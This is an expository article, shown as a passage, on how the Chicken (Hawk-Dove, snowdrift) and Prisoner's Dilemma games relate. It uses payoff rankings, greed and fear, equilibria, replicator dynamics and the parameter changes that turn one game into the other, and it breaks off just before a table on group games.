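# Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma: how the two games are related and when one becomes the other

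## The two games and the payoff ranking that separates them

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are game theory models in which two players each choose between two moves, conventionally called "cooperate" and "defect", without knowing the other's choice. In both games, each player does better when both cooperate than when both defect, and does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The games differ in the worst result, which is cooperating while the other defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and mutual defection in Chicken. Economists and political scientists usually use the name Chicken, while biologists mostly call the game Hawk-Dove or the snowdrift game.

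### Four stories

A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. "Cooperate" here means cooperating with the other suspect by staying silent, not cooperating with the prosecutor.

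The other three stories all describe Chicken. In the first, two drivers race towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face as the "chicken", but if neither swerves, they crash. In the second, two animals compete for a territory. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove only displays, and leaves if the other attacks. In the third, a blizzard traps two cars on either side of a snowdrift, and each driver can shovel or stay in the warm. If only one shovels, both still get home.

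| Story | Cooperate / defect | T: defect on a cooperator | R: both cooperate | S: cooperate alone | P: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two suspects | stay silent / confess | go free | token sentence | long sentence | prison with early parole |
| Two drivers | swerve / drive straight | win | tie | lose face | crash |
| Two animals | Dove / Hawk | take the territory | even chance of it, no injury | leave with nothing, unhurt | fight and risk injury |
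| Two cars | shovel / stay in the car | get home for free | get home, share the work | get home, do all the work | stay stuck |

The letters stand for temptation (T), reward (R), sucker's payoff (S) and punishment (P). The suspects' payoffs rank T > R > P > S, which defines the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs in the other three rows rank T > R > S > P, which defines Chicken. EvoLudo, a set of online tutorials on evolutionary games, describes this ranking as the only formal difference between the two. The animals are playing Chicken only if an injury does more harm than the territory is worth, and the cars only if getting home is worth the trouble of digging alone.

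Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested the Prisoner's Dilemma in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists, and the name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policy of East and West to Chicken, which he described as a sport of "youthful degenerates". Maynard Smith and Price introduced the Hawk strategy to biology in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), and the economist Robert Sugden introduced the snowdrift game in 1986.

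### Best replies and equilibria

Suppose getting home is worth 10 to each driver at the snowdrift and staying stuck is worth 0. Clearing the drift subtracts 6 from a driver's payoff if he digs alone, or 3 from each driver's payoff if both dig. Then T = 10, R = 7, S = 4 and P = 0, which makes this a game of Chicken. Each entry below is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
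|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7 | 4 |
| **Defect** | 10 | 0 |

With a bigger drift that costs 14 to clear, T = 10, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −4, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −4 |
| **Defect** | 10 | 0 |

A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply both to a cooperator (10 against 3) and to a defector (0 against −4). This makes it a dominant strategy, one that gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a player can choose it without guessing the other's thinking or knowing the other's payoffs. Both players defect and get 0, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player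 gains by changing alone. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, describe the strategies in an equilibrium as best responses to each other.

Chicken has no dominant strategy. The best reply to a cooperator is to defect (10 rather than 7), but the best reply to a defector is to cooperate (4 rather than 0). The game therefore has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in each of which one player cooperates and gets 4 while the other defects and gets 10. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they get 10, and the payoffs don't determine which one will occur.

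Chicken has a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If the other player cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns 7x + 4(1 − x) on average and defecting earns 10x. These are equal when 4 + 3x = 10x, so x = 4/7. When both players cooperate with this probability, neither can gain by switching, because both moves earn the same on average. Each player then earns an average of 40/7, or about 5.71, and both defect in 9 out of 49 encounters, or about 18% of the time.

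### Greed and fear

Two payoff differences measure the incentives to defect. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating. Fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, use the words only for these payoff differences, not for anything a player feels.

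In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed is 7 and fear is 4, so both give a player a reason to defect. In the Chicken example, greed is 3 and fear is −4, so only greed does, and a player facing a defector does better by cooperating.

The other two games are the Stag Hunt and Harmony. The Stag Hunt has fear without greed (R > T and P > S). Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so the best reply is to copy the other player. Harmony has neither fear nor greed (R > T and S > P), so cooperating is the best reply whatever the other player does. In an aside, Kitts and colleagues describe the Stag Hunt as lacking fear and the snowdrift game as lacking greed, but by their own definitions the Stag Hunt lacks greed and the snowdrift game lacks fear.

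### What happens in a population

Rational players might reason their way to an equilibrium, but animals do not reason about payoffs. Evolutionary game theory replaces reasoning with reproduction. Picture a large population in which some individuals always cooperate and the rest always defect, and in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Such a population is well-mixed. Payoffs translate into offspring, or, among people, into imitators. If x is the share of cooperators, the average payoffs of the two types are

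f_C = xR + (1 − x)S  
f_D = xT + (1 − x)P

The replicator equation is the rule that a strategy spreads at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With two strategies it reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

and the last bracket can be rewritten in terms of greed and fear:

f_C − f_D = −[x · greed + (1 − x) · fear]

Greed is weighted by the share of cooperators, x, because only a cooperator can be exploited, and fear is weighted by the share of defectors, 1 − x. Neither share can be negative, so the signs of greed and fear determine what kind of outcome the population reaches.

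| Game | Greed | Fear | Where a well-mixed population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | positive | positive | all defect |
| Chicken | positive | negative | a stable mixture |
| Stag Hunt | negative | positive | all cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Harmony | negative | negative | all cooperate |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example the square bracket is 7x + 4(1 − x), which is positive at every x, so cooperators decline until none are left, even if they start in the majority. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) analyzes the donation game, the simplest version, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. Greed and fear then both equal c, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −cx(1 − x). Defectors took over even when there were 19 cooperators for every defector at the start. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by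 the factor e^(−ct), so a population that starts at 19 to 1 is evenly split when ct reaches about 2.9.

In the Stag Hunt, the outcome depends on how many players cooperate at the start. With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, greed is −1 and fear is 1. Cooperation spreads if more than half the players initially cooperate and dies out if fewer than half do.

Chicken gives the opposite pattern. The example has dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4 − 7x). When fewer than 4/7 of the population cooperate, cooperators out-earn defectors and spread, and when more than 4/7 cooperate they lose ground. For any game of Chicken the resting point is where greed and the (negative) fear cancel, x(T − R) = (1 − x)(S − P), which gives the stable share of cooperators:

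x* = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R))

With the example's numbers this is 4/(4 + 3) = 4/7. It matches the mixed equilibrium because both require the two moves to earn the same payoff. According to *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009), the population reaches this point from any starting mixture that contains both types.

The stable share of cooperators can be small. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) gives a snowdrift example with payoffs T = 1.8, R = 1, S = 0.2 and P = 0.01, where a cooperator who meets a defector earns only slightly more than a defector who meets one. The formula gives a share of about 0.19, so about four in five individuals defect.

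Biologists have a further test for whether such a state will last. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot invade once the strategy is common. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the conditions. Strategy I is stable if it earns more against I than any alternative J does. If the two tie against I, then I must earn more against J than J earns against itself. Defecting meets the first condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a defector among defectors gets 0 and an invading cooperator gets −4. Neither pure move is stable in Chicken, because a defector among cooperators gets 10 while they get 7, and a cooperator among defectors gets 4 while they get 0.

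The strategy "cooperate with probability 4/7" does pass, by the second condition. Every strategy earns 5.71 against it, but it earns 16/7, or 2.29, against a pure defector, while a defector earns 0 against another defector. It earns 58/7, or 8.29, against a pure cooperator, while a cooperator earns 7 against another cooperator. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a population can produce such a mixture with either every individual varying its behaviour or each sticking to one move and the two types coexisting in the right proportion.

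The mixture is stable only if players cannot tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith and Parker find that it stops being stable in Hawk-Dove when one animal arrives before the other and both can see which came first. Two conventions replace it, "fight if first, retreat if late" and the reverse. These are the two lopsided equilibria of Chicken, with order of arrival deciding who gets the higher payoff.

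### Why Chicken is still a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each has a reason not to. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, argue that Chicken is a social dilemma even though cooperation survives in it, because a population at the stable mixture earns less than a population of cooperators would. In the example, players earn 5.71 each at the mixture and would earn 7 each under full cooperation.

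In every game of Chicken, players at the stable mixture earn less on average than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Both types earn the same there, and a cooperator's payoff is a weighted average of R and S, which is smaller than R. In the example, all of the loss comes from the 18% of encounters in which both players defect, because a cooperator and a defector together earn 10 + 4 = 14, the same as two cooperators.

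The Prisoner's Dilemma example is harsher because its population ends with a payoff of 0 out of a possible 3. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) therefore classes the snowdrift game as only a "weak" social dilemma.

Full cooperation beats the stable mixture in every game of Chicken, but if T + S exceeds 2R, some other mixture does better still. Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests among five fighting strategies, including Hawk and a peaceful one called Mouse. Taken alone, those two form a game of Chicken with T = 80, R = 29, S = 19.5 and P = −19.5. The formula puts the stable share of Mouse at 43%, with an average payoff of 23.6, which is below the 29 of an all-Mouse population. But a population with 77% Mouse would average 33.8. Two Mice display at each other for as long as a contest can last, whereas a Mouse that meets a Hawk runs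 at once and saves time for both, so having some Hawks raises the average.

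## Why rescaling the payoffs cannot turn one game into the other

Payoff numbers depend on the units. If the drivers at the snowdrift count their gains in pence instead of pounds, every payoff grows a hundredfold and they still face the same choice. No conversion, even a less obvious one, turns Chicken into the Prisoner's Dilemma, so results about one game cannot be carried over to the other this way. The reason is easier to see after separating three things people mean when they call two games "the same".

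Two games can have the same ranking of outcomes, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are each defined by their ranking. Two games can also have the same best replies, so that a player who knows the other's move would answer it the same way in both. Finally, they can have the same population dynamics, so that the share of cooperators rises and falls in the same way in both.

Ranking the payoffs separates more games than comparing best replies does. Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 orders, but these give only 12 distinct symmetric games because the names of the two moves are arbitrary. *Evolutionary game theory* sorts the 12 into three groups by their equilibria and by how populations playing them evolve under the replicator equation. Six games have a dominant move, as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony do, three behave like the Stag Hunt, and three behave like Chicken. Games in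 the same group can still have different shares of cooperators. For example, the snowdrift games with 4/7 and 19% cooperators are both Chicken.

### Changes that preserve best replies

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* that two kinds of change to the payoffs leave a game's equilibria unchanged. One multiplies all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number. The other adds a constant to all of a player's payoffs against one given move of the opponent, that is, to both T and R or to both S and P. Adding the constant does not affect the player's choice because the player cannot control the opponent's move.

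The effect on greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) takes three lines:

multiply all payoffs by k > 0: greed becomes k · greed, and fear becomes k · fear  
add a to T and R: (T + a) − (R + a) = T − R, so greed stays the same  
add b to S and P: (P + b) − (S + b) = P − S, so fear stays the same

Rescaling the payoffs never changes the sign of greed or fear. Fear is positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma and negative in Chicken, so no combination of rescalings can turn one game into the other.

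Relabelling the moves doesn't help either, because it leaves the product greed × fear unchanged. If a player swaps the names of their own moves, both differences change sign, and if the other player swaps names, the two differences trade places. Rescaling multiplies the product by k², which is positive, so its sign stays the same. The product is 7 × 4 = 28 in the Prisoner's Dilemma example and 3 × (−4) = −12 in the Chicken example, so nothing on the list can turn one into the other. A positive product means that the player has a dominant move.

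Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considered all transformations that act on each player's payoffs separately, strategy by strategy, and showed that only the positive affine ones, which multiply by a positive number and add constants, preserve the equilibria of every game. There is a little more freedom if the mixed equilibrium may move and only the best replies to cooperation and to defection have to stay the same. Marris and colleagues show that one may then multiply T and R by one positive number and S and P by another. Doubling T and R in the Chicken example gives T = 20, R = 14, S = 4 and P = 0. Greed rises from 3 to 6 and the stable share of cooperators falls from 4/7 to 2/5, but T still exceeds R and S still exceeds P, so the game is still Chicken.

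If greed is plotted on the horizontal axis and fear on the vertical, the Prisoner's Dilemma example sits at (7, 4), about 30 degrees above the horizontal, and the Chicken example at (3, −4), about 53 degrees below it. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number moves a point along its ray from the origin without changing its angle, and adding constants doesn't move it at all, so rescaling cannot turn one example into the other. Marris and colleagues use such angles, one per player, to measure the distance between games, reducing the eight payoffs of a two-player, two-move game to two numbers.

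They also sort all such games into 15 classes by best replies alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma falls into a class they name Dominant, and Chicken into one they name Coordination, together with the Stag Hunt. Chicken and the Stag Hunt share a class because swapping the names of one player's moves turns Chicken's best reply, doing the opposite of the other player, into the Stag Hunt's, doing the same. This relabeling requires two distinguishable players. In a single population whose members can't tell their roles apart, nobody can relabel only one side, which is why *Evolutionary game theory* keeps Chicken and the Stag Hunt in separate groups.

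### When the dynamics stay the same

In a well-mixed population, payoff changes that don't change greed or fear also don't change the replicator equation. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of opponents, so an added constant raises both average payoffs equally and cancels out. Multiplying all payoffs by k only makes the population change k times as fast.

In other models, players interact only with neighbours and copy those who do well. A bonus for every defecting neighbour then favours players who have many such neighbours, which can change who gets copied. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) point out in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that even adding a constant to all four payoffs alters the results when players copy with a probability proportional to payoff, because it strengthens or weakens selection.

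The pace of reproduction can also make the two games behave alike. The replicator equation assumes that individuals play many games before anyone reproduces. *Evolutionary game theory* considers the opposite extreme, in which a single pair plays and one of those two then reproduces. When two players of the same type meet, the offspring has that type whatever they earned, so R and P have no effect. The population can change only when a cooperator meets a defector, and then the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Since T > S in both games, defectors take over in both from almost any starting point, and the stable mixture with 19% cooperators in the snowdrift example disappears. So the claim that Chicken sustains cooperation and the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't applies to slow selection in a well-mixed population, and it can fail in a different model with the same payoffs.

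### How a constant can remove the dilemma

A change in payoffs can leave the players' behaviour the same but alter why that behaviour matters. Suppose an insurer pays each driver 5 whenever the *other* driver stays in the car. This adds 5 to S and P, but each driver chooses as before because they can't affect their own payout.

| Game | T | R | S | P | Greed | Fear | Average payoff where the population settles | Payoff if all cooperate |
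|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, with 5 added to S and P | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Chicken | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −4 | 5.71 | 7 |
| The same, with 8 added to S and P | 10 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 | −4 | 9.14 | 7 |

In the second row everyone still defects, but mutual defection now gives each player 5 and mutual cooperation gives 3. The ranking has become T > P > R > S, a game known as Deadlock, so persuading both drivers to dig would make them worse off. Marris and colleagues put Deadlock in the same class as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is right for predicting play. Similarly, adding 8 to S and P in the Chicken example leaves the population at 4/7 cooperators, but it now earns more there than it would if everyone cooperated.

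The step also works in reverse, since subtracting the same constant from S and P can turn a game in which defection harms nobody into a Prisoner's Dilemma. An observer who sees only which type spreads therefore can't tell whether there is a social dilemma. That depends on how R compares with P, or with the average payoff at the mixture, and neither comparison can be inferred from best replies.

### The map of payoff swaps

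Rescaling can't turn one game into the other, but changing the ranking can, and the smallest such change is enough. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published a taxonomy of two-player, two-move games. They counted 78 distinct games without ties, allowing the two players to have different rankings, and 12 of these are symmetric. *The Topology of the 2x2 Games* (2005), by David Robinson and David Goforth, arranges the games as a map on which neighbouring games differ by one swap of two adjacent ranks for one player. Each player has three such swaps (lowest two, middle two, highest two), so every game has six neighbours.

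The sociologist Bryan Bruns uses the map to look for ways out of social dilemmas. His *From Tragedy to Win-win* (2018) shows how four symmetric games connect when both players' payoffs change together.

| Game | Ranking | After swapping the lowest two | After swapping the highest two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Prisoner's Dilemma | Harmony |
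| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Harmony | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Stag Hunt | Chicken |

Bruns calls the last game Concord and uses "Harmony" for a slightly different ranking, but cooperation is dominant in both. The table follows from the signs of fear and greed. In these four games, S and P are the lowest two payoffs, so swapping them reverses the sign of fear. T and R are the highest two, so swapping them reverses the sign of greed. Swapping the middle two payoffs changes neither sign. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that swap exchanges R and P and produces Deadlock, the game that the insurer created.

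Whether a situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken depends on how bad mutual defection is. Bruns gives the example of fishing crews who compete by buying bigger boats. If fishing stays somewhat profitable after they all buy bigger boats, the crews are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the stock collapses and nobody earns anything, Chicken is the better model.

Bruns also observes that Chicken is one swap per player away from Harmony while the Prisoner's Dilemma is two, and suggests that Chicken may therefore be easier to solve. That inference is weak, because the map counts swaps without measuring their size. In a Chicken game with T = 10 and R = 1, making cooperation dominant requires closing a gap of 9 between T and R. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3.1, R = 3, P = 0.1 and S = 0, two changes of slightly more than 0.1 are enough.

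### Called Bluff: when only one player's payoffs change

Each swap changes only one player's payoffs, so making one swap in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces a game in which one player has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and the other has Chicken payoffs. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing refer to this game as Called Bluff in *Conflict among Nations* (1977), their study of bargaining between states.

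Two drivers, Ann and Bob, are stuck at the snowdrift, and getting home is worth 10 to each. Ann has a bad back, so clearing the drift lowers her payoff by 14 if she digs alone and by 7 if they share the work. It lowers Bob's by 6 or 3. Ann's payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma example, and Bob's are those of the Chicken example. Each cell gives Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob digs | Bob stays in the car |
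|---|---|---|
| **Ann digs** | 3, 7 | −4, 10 |
| **Ann stays in the car** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

Staying in the car is dominant for Ann. Bob has no dominant move, but if he knows Ann's payoffs he can work out that she will stay, so he digs and gets 4 rather than 0. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives Ann her best outcome and Bob his second-worst. Bob might threaten to stay in the car too, but carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than digging, so Ann can call his bluff. In a crisis between states, Ann is like a government that would rather fight than give in, and Bob is like one that would rather give in than fight.

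If Bob wrongly believes that Ann is also playing Chicken, he may hold out, hoping she will dig, and both will stay stuck.

Called Bluff isn't a social dilemma, since no other outcome is better for both players. Bruns sees a danger here for anyone trying to reform a Prisoner's Dilemma step by step. The player who already gets the best outcome has no reason to let the reform continue, and might even start it in bad faith to create the half-way situation. For example, if someone offered Ann a machine that cut her digging costs to Bob's, the game would become Chicken, and at the mixed equilibrium she would average 5.71 instead of a certain 10, so she does better by refusing the machine.

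The best-reply classification puts this intermediate game in a different class from both of its neighbours. Marris and colleagues call this class Samaritan, and in it exactly one player has a dominant move. If games are drawn uniformly at random from the space of angles that Marris and colleagues use, half fall in this class, a quarter in the Prisoner's Dilemma class and an eighth in the Chicken class.

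### The tie between the games: the weak Prisoner's Dilemma

Payoffs that change gradually from S < P to S > P must pass through S = P. Much of the research on spatial cooperation uses this tie. In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid and set T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0, with b between 1 and 2. Each player faced its eight neighbours and itself, then copied the highest scorer in that group. Cooperators survived in clusters, and the game became a standard model.

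Papers label this game differently. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) calls it a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma. *Collective behavior and evolutionary games* (2013) says the simplification loses little generality, but notes that the game is usually called the "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma because P no longer exceeds S. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) gives the most accurate of the three descriptions, calling it the interface between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game.

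With greed b − 1 and fear 0, defecting is better against a cooperator and makes no difference against a defector. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so are the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, as in Chicken. Nowak and May's game has exactly these best replies, although Marris and colleagues, who give the pattern its own class, Daredevil, believe that nobody had studied it before.

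Defectors still take over a well-mixed population, but the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x), so cooperators decline more slowly as they become rarer. With b = 1.5 and 1% cooperators, their share shrinks at a rate of about 0.5% per unit of time. Lowering S to −0.5 creates a fear of 0.5 and raises the rate to about 50%.

On a grid, the missing fear can determine whether clusters of cooperators grow. Under Nowak and May's rules, a cooperator on a straight front between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors meets six cooperators, counting itself, and three defectors, and scores 6 + 3S. A defector at the front meets three cooperators and scores 3b. The defectors at the front switch to cooperating if 6 + 3S > 3b, or b < 2 + S. At the tie, where S = 0, cooperators advance for every b below 2. At S = −0.5 they advance only if b is below 1.5, and at S = −1 they never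 advance in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where b must exceed 1.

A result from the tie S = P is therefore about greed alone. Reporting it as a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma ignores the penalty for cooperating with a defector, which separates that game from Chicken. Roca and colleagues tested how far the finding extends by simulating S from −1 to 0 and T from 1 to 2, with R = 1 and P = 0. The grid had a negligible effect on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players compared themselves with one random neighbour and copied with a probability proportional to that neighbour's advantage. It helped notably only under Nowak and May's copy-the-best rule. Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002) had reported that space promotes cooperation in a "small but important parameter range" of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Roca and colleagues reply that Hauert's simulations with chance in the copying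 ran for less than a tenth of the time needed to reach a steady state.

Setting P = S is defensible if one also checks values of P above and below S. In *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) ran most of their simulations at P = S = 0, in a model where players could cut links to defectors or move away. The outcomes were much the same when they set P above or below S.

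## Changing the prize, the cost or the size of the group

A change in the stakes turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma if it makes fear positive while greed stays positive and mutual cooperation remains better than mutual defection. In the stories about animals and drivers, changing a single quantity can be enough to turn one game into the other.

### The value of the prize and the cost of an injury

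Two animals compete for a territory worth V, and an animal that loses a fight suffers an injury that costs it C. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the territory, so T = V and S = 0. Two Doves each have an even chance of getting it, so R = V/2. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining V and an even chance of losing C, so P = (V − C)/2. Then

greed = T − R = V/2  
fear = P − S = (V − C)/2

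Greed is always positive. Fear is negative when C > V, which makes the game Chicken, and positive when V > C, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. R exceeds P by C/2 in both cases, so two Doves always do better than two Hawks.

The stable mixture has a Dove share of (C − V)/C and a Hawk share of V/C. In the table, the prize stays at V = 4 while the cost of an injury rises.

| Injury cost C | T | R | S | P | Game | Share of Hawks | Average payoff |
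|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | tie | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Chicken | 67% | 0.67 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 | Chicken | 33% | 1.33 |

As C falls towards 4, the border between the two games, the share of Hawks rises smoothly to 1, and it stays at 1 if C falls further. With C = 4.1 the game is still Chicken, but about 98% of the animals are Hawks, so an observer would have trouble telling this population from one in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

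The average payoff is lowest at the border, where C = V, so making fights more dangerous first hurts the population and then helps it. One of the two animals in each contest gets the territory, whichever moves they choose, so the average payoff is V/2 minus the average harm from injuries. While everyone is a Hawk, that harm is C/2 per animal and grows with C. Once C exceeds V, only a fraction (V/C)² of contests are fights, so the harm per animal is (V/C)² × C/2 = V²/(2C), which shrinks as C grows. With V = 4, raising C from 6 to 12 doubles the harm from each injury but cuts fights from 44% of contests to 11%. The average payoff is 1 at C = 2 and doesn't return to 1 until C reaches 8.

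A better prize can also leave the animals worse off. Suppose an injury reduces an animal's payoff by 6. If the territory is worth 3, half the animals are Hawks and the average payoff is 0.75. The average falls to 0.67 if the territory is worth 4 and to 0 if it is worth 6, because the extra fights destroy more than the extra value adds. When the territory is worth more than 6, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and every animal fights. Fights can't become more frequent, so the average payoff rises with the territory's value and reaches 1 when the territory is worth 8.

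### The cost of digging

The snowdrift game has the same kind of border. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the drift costs c, which two diggers split. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0, so

greed = c/2  
fear = c − b

The game is Chicken when c is less than b. Doebeli and Hauert note that it becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when c lies between b and 2b. When c exceeds 2b, R falls below P and the game is Deadlock. If b = 10, the costs in the two earlier examples, 6 and 14, fall on either side of the border between Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

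| Digging cost c | R | S | Game | Share of cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | Chicken | 89% | 8.89 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | Chicken | 57% | 5.71 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 1 | Chicken | 18% | 1.82 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | tie | 0% | 0 |
| 14 | 3 | −4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0 |
| 24 | −2 | −14 | Deadlock | 0% | 0 |

Whether a higher cost favours cooperation depends on who bears it. In Hawk-Dove, two defectors who meet bear the cost C, so raising it moves the game towards Chicken. In the snowdrift game, cooperators bear the cost c, so raising it moves the game towards the Prisoner's Dilemma.

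Apart from this difference in labels, the two models are the same game. Subtracting S = b − c from all four snowdrift payoffs leaves c, c/2, 0 and c − b, which are the Hawk-Dove payoffs for a prize V = c and an injury cost C = 2b − c. The drift that costs 6 to clear becomes a fight over a territory worth 6, with injuries that cost 14. In effect, the drivers are competing to avoid digging. The condition C > V becomes 2b − c > c, or b > c, and the Hawk share V/C becomes c/(2b − c), which is the share of defectors that Doebeli and Hauert give.

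The constant doesn't affect the mixture, but it changes what the players earn. That is why the average payoff in the snowdrift table falls to zero and stays there. The two models share the size of the loss from defection. As the cost varies, the gap between the average payoff and R is widest at the border, where it is 2 in the Hawk-Dove table and 5 in the snowdrift table.

### Why a pair of cooperators earns no more than a mixed pair

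In both models 2R = T + S, so a pair's total payoff is the same whether one player cooperates or both do. Two Doves get one territory in total, as do a Hawk and a Dove. Two diggers earn 2b − c in total, as do a digger and a driver who stays in the car.

Many definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma add a condition to the ranking of the payoffs, 2R > T + S. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* (Ito, Katsumata and colleagues, 2017) includes it. Under this condition, two players who meet repeatedly earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas that come from Hawk-Dove and the snowdrift game, 2R equals T + S, so both patterns earn the same, and theorems about repeated play that need the strict inequality don't apply. If Doves also lose time or energy by displaying at each other, as the Mice did in Maynard Smith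 and Price's simulations, 2R drops below T + S and taking turns earns more than steady cooperation.

The equality also limits which Prisoner's Dilemmas these models can produce. It means that R − S equals greed (T − R). Since R > P in a Prisoner's Dilemma, fear (P − S) must be smaller than R − S, and therefore smaller than greed. The models therefore cannot produce the donation game, in which greed equals fear. Setting C = 0 in Hawk-Dove makes greed and fear equal, but then two Hawks do as well as two Doves, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

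The difference matters to anyone who tries to solve the dilemma by paying cooperators. A payment of a to each driver who digs adds a to R and S, which lowers both greed and fear by a. When the drift costs 14 to clear, greed is 7 and fear is 4, so a payment between 4 and 7 turns the game into Chicken and a payment above 7 turns it into Harmony. In a donation game where greed and fear are both 5, a payment below 5 doesn't change the best replies and a payment above 5 produces Harmony, so the game never becomes Chicken.

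### Larger groups

Much shared work involves more than two players. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, model a group of N players in which each cooperator pays c. The first contribution produces a benefit b, which all N members share equally, including the contributor. Each further contribution is worth w times the one before. In a group with k cooperators the payoffs are

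defector: (b/N)(1 + w + w² + … + w^(k−1))  
cooperator: the same, minus c

If w is below 1, returns diminish. Hauert and colleagues give the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to turn their surroundings into food. The first cell to secrete it may save the group from starving, but extra food is worth less and less. If w is above 1, each contribution adds more than the last, as when a chemical reaction's speed rises more than proportionally with the concentration of an enzyme. The two drivers at the snowdrift are the case N = 2 with b = 20, c = 6 and w = 0.3.

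A player with j cooperators among the others gains (b/N)w^j − c by cooperating too. Greed and fear therefore have direct counterparts in a group:

fear = c − b/N (nobody else cooperates)  
greed = c − (b/N)w^(N−1) (everybody else does)

A lone contributor comes out ahead if b/N > c, that is, if its own share of the benefit exceeds its cost. If this condition fails and w is below 1, defecting is better whatever the others do, because every later contribution is worth even less. If the condition holds, cooperators can invade a population of defectors, then coexist with them if greed is positive or take over if it is negative.

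To find the mixture, suppose that groups form at random in a population with a share x of cooperators. Averaged over all the groups a player might land in, the gain from cooperating is (b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c. Setting this to zero gives

x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − w)

which agrees with the formula that Hauert and colleagues print. One of their figure captions gives the value of w that separates coexistence from full cooperation as (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). That is a slip, since the ratio should be cN/b, as it is in their main text.

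The next table uses b = 12, c = 2 and w = 0.5. The average payoff at the mixture simplifies to (b/N − c)/(1 − w).

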